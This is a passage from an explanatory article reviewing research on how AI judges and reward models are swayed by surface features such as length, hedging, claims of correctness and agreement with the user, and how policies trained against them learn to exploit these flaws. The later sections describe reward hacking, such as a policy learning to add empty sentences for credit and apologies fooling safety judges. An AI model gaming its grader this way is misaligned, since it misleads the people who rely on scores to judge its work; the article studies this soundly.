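| Comment saying the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment suggesting an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| An unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The claim of correctness made GPT-4o more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. It had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, which passed 41.9% of incorrect Python programs, up from 16.5%. The misleading comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o, but they are also the least clear example of a surface feature. A human reviewer would be right to object to a comment that misdescribes the code, but should not conclude from it that the program gives wrong answers.

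A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding more did. With eight unused functions, which made the programs more than five times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs, up from 36.5%. It also became more lenient as random variable names grew longer. Rees's style program had also measured name length, as a sign of readability, but random 24-letter names are hard to read.

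Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced the effect of misleading comments, but the claim of correctness still raised the share of incorrect programs Gemini accepted by 6.7 percentage points. All their judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for newer models.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and changed the notes that accompanied it. Their judges chose between two solutions, only one of which was correct. One note described the first solution's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. With this note, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first solution to code-writing problems about 92% of the time, whether or not that solution was correct. The model was already a poor judge without the note, choosing the first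 solution 61% of the time when it was correct and 56% when it wasn't.

The study's GPT judge was much more accurate, but notes affected it too. When a note described the correct solution as a refined version of the other, the judge's accuracy on code-writing problems rose from 80% to 89%. This gain may not reflect better judgment, because Zhao and colleagues always showed this judge the correct solution first and attached the favourable note to it. But when the judge chose between two unit tests, a note crediting the correct one to a well-known model lowered accuracy from 77% to 63%.

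## Which surface features do reward models reward?

A reward model learns only from people's choices between answers, so it can reward any feature that preferred answers tend to share, even if that feature had nothing to do with why people preferred them.

### How a feature gains weight

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

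P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice people made.

A toy reward model scores an answer using two inputs, whether its advice is correct (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. The score is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at 0. We train the model on one pair of answers about how to treat a burn. The preferred answer is correct and has 200 words, while the rejected one wrongly recommends butter and has 100.

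Both answers score 0 at first, so P is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one training step raises each weight by (1 − P) times the difference between the answers on that feature. Both differences are 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. The person chose the first answer because it was correct, but length gains as much weight as correctness because the pair doesn't show which feature mattered. The model now scores a correct 50-word answer at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong 250-word answer at 1.25.

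If the correct answer in a second pair is 100 words shorter than the wrong one, the next step raises the weight on correctness to 1 and returns the weight on length to 0. In this example, length keeps its weight if preferred answers are longer more often than they are shorter. Real reward models also don't receive correctness as an input, so they must infer it from the text, and length is much easier to detect.

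*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a real set of training pairs in which the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones and had more hedging (phrases that express uncertainty). Training on these pairs raised the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26 on a separate set of answers.

### Early findings on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how a slight imbalance in the data could become a strong preference for length. They trained reward models on three datasets, then used those models to train policies.

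| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack Exchange (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

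The third row compares answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The win rates measure how often the trained policy beat the original one. By that measure, rewarding only closeness to a target length worked about as well as using the reward model. However, AI annotators picked the winners and may have favoured longer answers too.

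Balancing the training pairs by length didn't reliably help. On Stack Exchange, it removed the correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs, and that the models' most confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer.

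### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Errors in a reward model matter more as a policy is optimised harder against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

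The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tried 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a different formula.

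Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra proxy point. The proxies probably also had systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

The gold model is itself a reward model. If it gave long answers higher scores, a proxy trained on its labels could learn to do the same, and length would count as quality in the experiment. The curve therefore shows how the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's, and it may understate how far both diverge from the actual quality of the answers.

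Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit that data places on the gain by only about 41%. They also used a reward model as the gold standard.

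### Changing one feature at a time

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether such biases persist in five reward models. One, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older language model. The other four were at or near the top of a public leaderboard. Three of the four belong to a family that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million preference pairs, which people and AI systems had selected from a pool of 40 million.

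To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. They also had a language model expand each correct answer to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one. The last column gives results after a repair explained below.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after repair |
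|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, and it did well with verbose correct answers only because it gave longer answers higher scores. DeBERTa was the worst of the five graders, but it would have ranked first on a test that used only verbose correct answers.

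The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the old preference for length went too far. Padding can make an answer worse, so some of the penalty may be justified, but a clumsy correct answer to a mathematics problem should still score higher than a wrong one.

Correlation alone would have given a different impression, because the newer models' scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But longer answers in that benchmark may be better on average.

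To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. A direct correct answer should arguably beat a hedged correct one, but both should beat a wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper writes "22.6%", but its figures for each model show that the unit is points.) The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

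The position of the correct option also affected reward models' accuracy. When Fein and colleagues moved it among positions A to D in multiple-choice mathematics questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, compared with 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models.

### Removing a direction

The repair works on a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. Fein and colleagues take the last set of activations before the score. To find a direction for length, they average these activations over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones and scale the result to length 1. If h is the list of activations for a new answer and p is this direction, the repair replaces h with

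h − (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how much of the direction the answer's activations contain, and the formula removes exactly that much.

In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights w. The repair then changes the score by −(p · h) × (w · p), where p · h is the amount of "length" in the answer and w · p is how much the model rewards it. Long answers lose points if the model rewards length and gain points if it penalises length. The same procedure can therefore correct both DeBERTa and the newer models without retraining.

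The length repair brought accuracy on verbose answers closer to accuracy on concise ones in all five models, although the change for Skywork Llama was not statistically significant. The equivalent repair for hedging reduced the average penalty from 22.6 points to roughly zero. It also made the preference for directness depend more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On a set of exam questions, Skywork Llama had preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time, even on questions it got wrong. After the repair, it did so 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong.

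Results for position were mixed. DeBERTa's standard deviation on the mathematics questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3, but Skywork Llama's stayed at about 7.7.

The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. The average RewardBench 2 score fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair and did not change after the hedging repair. Still, Fein and colleagues warn that correcting a single feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

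### Agreement and familiar style

The same repair failed to correct the preference for agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is 12", to each question and looked at questions the reward model could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred answers that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

Removing a direction for agreement often made reward models less likely to side with a wrong user, but it also removed useful agreement. On one set of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B's rate of siding with a wrong user fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model would otherwise get wrong, its rate of siding with a correct user fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. A user's suggestion is often evidence about the right answer, and the activations for good and bad agreement were hard to tell apart, so subtracting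 the direction removed both. Length was easier to remove in the mathematics test because the extra words carried little information about whether the answer was correct.

The evidence on style is weaker. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely it was than the other nine to write a given answer, then correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

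Fein and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar styles. But this test did not hold quality fixed, so answers that resemble Qwen's may have been better. They also argue that removing one direction can't fix the problem, because style is entangled with content. That is plausible, but their evidence is mixed. A simple classifier could detect style from the activations only moderately well, which suggests a complicated pattern. But after they removed one direction, the classifier did little better than chance, much as it did for length.

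### Benchmarks that control style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around the conflict between style and correctness. In one example, a reward model scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 points to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

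RM-Bench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and writes both in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In Normal comparisons, the two answers have the same style. The more elaborate answer is the correct one in Easy comparisons and the incorrect one in Hard comparisons. A grader that ignored style would do equally well on all three. In 2024, a leading reward model scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

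Three papers tested ways to correct reward models' preference for surface features. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, gave some training pairs more weight and others less. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an existing method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimated effect. As a comparison for their own method, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measured the average difference between a model's activations on formatted and plain answers, then subtracted it from the model's activations.

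| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length estimate subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024), original | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024), formatting difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |

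Reweighting narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard but barely changed Normal, so the model relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, so their result is not an independent test. After the length correction, FsfairX did better on Hard than on Easy, so the correction went too far and the model must have begun to favour plainer answers. The last row has the table's best Hard score but is the worst grader, because its Normal score is close to chance. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every answer, whereas Fein and colleagues removed only what each answer contained.

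Newer results suggest that the problem persists. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them released in 2024. The models scored between 45% and 60% on Hard, with a mean of 52.5%, and a small Skywork model from 2025 scored highest. They did worse on a set of real human preferences that conflict with style, agreeing with people about a third of the time on average. Editing the weights that produce the final score raised the mean on Hard to 60.8%.

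General benchmarks can hide these faults or reward new ones. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting were typical of rejected answers, so a reward model could gain points just by penalizing them.

### When length is part of quality

A longer answer often says more, so a reward model can favor some longer answers without being biased. Adding "Go to hospital if the burn is on your face" would improve the burn advice, while "Burns can happen to anyone" would only make it longer.

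*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates the amount of information in an answer from its desirability, which covers qualities such as relevance and logic. When researchers asked a model for concise, ordinary or detailed answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. A grader with no preference for length here would have to ignore or penalise the extra information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but also questions whether human preferences are independent of length, since users sometimes ask for detail.

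This also complicates RM-Bench. Its concise answers to general questions average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while its detailed correct ones average 351, so they differ in content as well as style. A reader could reasonably prefer a thorough answer with one minor error to a single correct sentence, but the Hard score would count that preference as a mistake.

Fein and colleagues use a better standard. They allow rewards to be related to length but require that, when correctness is fixed, verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer win. This is easy to check in school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. They acknowledge that it is harder to check for open-ended questions. For advice about a burn, someone would first have to decide which of the extra sentences were worth reading.

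## Does an AI judge that can read the rubric measure what the rubric says?

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge gets its standards in writing. If the rubric requires an answer to say which burns need emergency care, the judge can look for that advice and ignore the answer's length. Researchers test whether judges do this by having them grade fixed answers that don't come from a policy trained on the judges' scores.

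### Padding that earns nothing

Some of the best results for AI judges come from Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* They studied a test where students explain how they would handle a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing about the schedule of a group project they lead. The test measures skills such as collaboration, and writing quality isn't supposed to count. GPT-5-series models look for relevant behaviour in each response, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns their findings into a score from 1 to 5.

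Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses and had the system score them again. In the table, d is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores.

| Change to the response | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Repeat the whole response | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restate the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
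| Add a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Submit it for another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Submit it for a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition had raised e-rater's scores, but it lowered scores here. Newer technology alone doesn't explain the difference. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which repetition raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale, even though the scoring program was built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

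Spelling also had little effect on the system's scores. Randomly altering 30% of the characters, which makes a text barely legible, lowered the average score only to 2.98. Rewriting the responses for different reading levels had small effects, with the most sophisticated versions averaging 3.22 and the simplest 2.89. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content.

The off-topic results are only partly reassuring, because responses submitted for the wrong question kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum score of 1. The original responses averaged 2.11 points above the minimum, and they still averaged 1.38 points above it when Walsh and Ivan submitted them for a different question about the same skill. A student who had memorised a good answer about collaboration could therefore get substantial credit for it on a question it didn't address. Walsh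 and Ivan also tried only one stock phrase, and they work for the company that runs the test.

Estonia's trial school-leaving exams provide further evidence in favour of AI judges. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had models grade each essay on nine criteria, with a separate request for each. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's total differed from the average of two human graders by 2.66 points out of 27. About two-thirds of its totals fell between the sum of the lower human marks and the sum of the higher ones. The twelfth-grade essays were harder to grade. GPT-4.1 scored them 4.68 points too high on average, and telling it not to be lenient reduced this only to 4.27.

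Karjus and colleagues also built an older kind of program that counted features such as spelling corrections. It matched or beat the language models on the criteria about language, most clearly on punctuation and spelling. The comparison favours the older program somewhat, because it learned from the human scores and could predict fractions of a point.

### Noticing when the meaning changes

As the word counter showed, agreement with people can't establish what a judge responds to. A judge should ignore most of Walsh and Ivan's edits, but Chen and colleagues also tested edits that should change the verdict. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Suppose the evidence shows only that a method may improve performance in one basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim too broad, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes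 it too strong.

Three people read every edited claim without knowing which version was the original, and the experiment included only edits that most of them thought had the intended effect.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Different register | No | 5.3% |
| Different clause order | No | 8.4% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
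| Using a stronger quantifier, such as "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

Overall, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the surface edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. A test with only surface edits would have made these judges look excellent.

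The second figure depends partly on how Chen and colleagues defined a verdict. They converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts using cut-offs that kept verdicts steady under surface edits. Some edits may have changed a score without moving it past a cut-off. Cut-offs that caught more of these edits would also have let formatting change the verdict more often.

All seven judges noticed broader claims more often than stronger ones. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise correct answers for hedging. The seven judges have a related weakness, since they usually didn't object when someone deleted a hedge that the evidence required.

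Chen and colleagues also explain why ordinary validation might miss such faults. On five public sets of labels that developers use to check judges, a program that saw only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67% of people's votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. A judge can evidently reach respectable agreement on these sets without understanding much, though some surface features probably accompany quality.

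### Separate criteria or one impression?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. When they used regression to predict the verdict from the five scores, the scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% when the model reasoned before answering and up to 90% when it didn't.

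Part of this gap may be legitimate. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, whereas the regression used the same formula for every question. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to safety on medical questions would look inconsistent. But this seems very unlikely to account for 90% of the variance. These are also old models, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, did best.

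Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. That could be a halo effect, but correct answers may also tend to be complete and well written. Comparing the judges with human graders would help separate these explanations.

Sunkavalli (2026) made that comparison in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of 12 judges, after registering the hypotheses and methods. The audit used a statistical model to predict each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. If a grader's mark for argument tends to be higher than predicted when the mark for grammar is, the leftover correlation suggests a halo.

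In the planned comparison, the average leftover correlation was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human graders, which narrowly met the registered standard for a larger halo in the judges. But the judges had graded Portuguese essays on one set of criteria, and the human graders had graded English essays on another. When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the English essays on the same traits as the human graders, the judges showed a smaller halo than the human graders.

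| | AI judges, median | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the same human graders had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis left out the judges. One possible reason for the difference is that the second analysis included 11 judges and only two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality came mostly from the judges. If a person liked an essay more than the judges did, that person's marks would be higher than expected on every trait, which would look like a halo.

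Asking judges to mark each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the leftover correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli tested this only on six cheaper judges, and it worked for five of them. At least some of the halo therefore comes from asking for all the marks at once.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside 25 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as chatbots. They took strong essays from a Taiwanese English test and had another model make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar. The difference between a model's activations on the good and bad versions gave a direction for that criterion. Huang and colleagues then added this direction while the model graded a worsened essay, whereas Fein and colleagues had removed a direction to reduce length bias.

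For five of the six criteria, adding the criterion's own direction raised the score, by between 0.17 and 0.36 points on average. But the vocabulary direction raised the score of an essay with bad grammar almost as much as the grammar direction did. Across all comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria don't work as separate controls. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because they measured the effect on an overall score. A grader that marked grammar and vocabulary independently and then added the marks might respond equally to a boost in either. Their better evidence is that most of the effect came from a component shared by all the directions for a task, and that the directions no longer raised the score once it was removed. This is consistent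 with a single general impression of quality, which the models may have learned from the way people grade.

The largest of these models had about 10 billion parameters, and the median correlation between a model's scores and human scores was only 0.41. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the much stronger models that developers can now use as judges.

Giving a judge more of the rubric doesn't always improve its agreement with human graders. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open models either a brief instruction or the full descriptions of each score level. For a single overall score, the full descriptions improved every model's agreement with human graders, and the best model's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60. For separate marks on content, organization and language, the full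 descriptions lowered every model's agreement. On another set of essays, scored on six traits, the best model's kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.24, although two other models improved slightly.

The judges may have misapplied the longer descriptions. Or the human graders may not have followed them closely, in which case a judge that did would agree less with the graders.

### Harsh judges and lenient ones

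Sunkavalli found that the judges differed much more in severity than in halo. On 977 Brazilian practice essays with scores from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in scores does not affect correlation, so someone who chose a judge by correlation would not notice that these two judges' averages were 219 points apart.

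Trained human graders differed much less than the AI judges. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained graders were about 1% of the scale apart, while those of the harshest and most lenient AI judges were 15% to 33% apart. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but in a fairer comparison, the AI judges' spread was still at least 7.6 times the human graders' spread.

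Whether a judge's severity matters depends on how people use the score. In the training method that Gunjal and colleagues used, each answer is scored relative to other answers to the same question, so a constant penalty cancels out. With a fixed pass mark, the same penalty can make a student fail. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample would have passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge.

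Scoring an essay several times doesn't fix a judge's harshness, because a judge can be consistently harsh. Nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for reliability after one attempt, and the other three needed two.

### When there is an answer to check

The studies above mostly concern essays. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of work from physics courses. They averaged the marks of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and calculated how well the resulting ranking matched the human one.

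| Work and information given to the judges | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions, correct solution | 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions, false solution | 0.77 |
| Essays, no guidance | 0.09 |
| Essays, marking guidance | −0.04 |
| Essays, marking guidance and graded examples | 0.03 |

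The three models that could read images also did well on graphs that students or AI models made with code, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.91. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, and students' mistakes might be easier or harder to grade.

The essay correlations are indistinguishable from zero, but this doesn't prove that the models were bad judges of essays. Five experienced human markers barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.05. Yeadon and colleagues report a reliability of 0.035 for a single marker, which a standard formula converts to 0.15 for the average of five, so even the average was mostly noise. A perfect judge of whatever the markers had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.39 (√0.15). With a maximum that low and 55 sets of essays, it is hard to distinguish a mediocre judge from a useless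 one.

The graded examples probably just showed the models what marks were usual. They reduced the average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed, but they didn't improve the ranking. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1 around a mean of 66, and averaging five markers whose marks were nearly unrelated shrinks that spread to about 3. A program that gave everyone 66 would therefore have had an average error of about 2 marks, lower than the models' 3.2.

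On questions with a definite answer, the models' mistakes are easier to interpret. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had scored zero. These answers had sensible units and formatting but the wrong number. One calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool from the weight of the water and left out air pressure, which accounts for most of the total.

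With the correct solution, such cases fell from 13 to 2. However, cases in which all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks rose from 9 to 12. Some of these answers were rounded or worded differently from the solution. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied a false solution, the average error was 32% of the available marks, up from 13% with no solution, because the models marked correct answers wrong for not matching it. The models had to give a mark without first writing out their reasoning, and they might have caught more of the false solution's errors if they had worked through the physics.

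### Four assumptions about AI judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that enthusiasm for AI judges rests on four assumptions: that they can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, can work at large scale and are cost-effective.

Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores may not be valid, and that studies often don't ask judges and people the same question. SummEval, a popular benchmark, includes human ratings of the fluency of news summaries. Of three papers that tested judges on it, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own. The third used the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", which usually refers to a speech disorder. The physics essays are an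 extreme case of the problem with human scores, because the markers hardly agreed on a ranking.

Most of the experiments on fixed answers concern the second assumption, that judges are capable. The results depend heavily on the task. Judges can ignore padding and rank physics answers well, but they often miss a small change in meaning or accept a wrong number in the right format. Chehbouni and colleagues add that a judge's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached a score. The studies they reviewed checked whether explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected the judge's actual reasons.

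There is a strong case that AI grading is cheap if we count only the price of grading. Karjus and colleagues paid about $20 for GPT-4.1 to grade nearly 800 ninth-grade essays on nine criteria each. That figure excludes the human grading needed to check the results. It also excludes the effects on human graders' jobs and the environment, which Chehbouni and colleagues want included.

Fixed answers test the assumption about scale least. Developers use judges to produce training data, reward models during training and evaluate the results, sometimes with closely related models in all three roles. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. They also describe how adding an apology to harmful content could lead safety judges to mistake it for harmless content. Through trial and error, a model in training can learn to exploit such a weakness in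 every answer, whereas the students and models in these experiments wrote their answers without seeing the judge's scores.

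## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric-based grader?

If a judge wrongly gives credit for a vague sentence about hospitals, a policy in training will write such sentences more often, and the judge will repeat its mistake more often. Three studies from 2026 tested for this by comparing the training reward with a second score meant to reflect the quality of the policy's answers.

### Scoring answers against each other

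All three studies used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Shan and Shao list GRPO or an extension of it for 9 of the 19 methods in their survey's main table. GRPO, as Gunjal and colleagues used it, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Larger advantages have more effect, up to a cap that keeps each update small.

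In the earlier burn example, the four answers without butter scored 12/14 and the other twelve scored 8/14. The average is 9/14 and the standard deviation is about 1.73/14, so the advantages are 1.73 for the four good answers and −0.58 for the rest.

Suppose all 16 answers leave out butter, and 4 of them add "Serious burns may require hospital treatment." A lenient grader gives those four 14/14 and the others 12/14. The gap is half as large as before, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. The policy therefore learns to add an empty sentence as fast as it learned to stop recommending butter.

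*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the answers in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Leniency or harshness that affects every answer in a group equally cancels out. The harmful errors are those that favour some answers in a group over others, and they should matter more as training goes on, because the real differences between the policy's answers shrink.

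The algorithm also can't separate the parts of an answer that earned points from the parts that didn't. If a high-scoring answer contains a false sentence that the rubric doesn't cover, training makes that sentence more probable too.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each subject they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. Three reference judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics but were not used in training.

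Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both training judges with the majority vote of the reference judges. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit.

To find out what the policy was learning from such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

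exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject ÷ weight of all new credits

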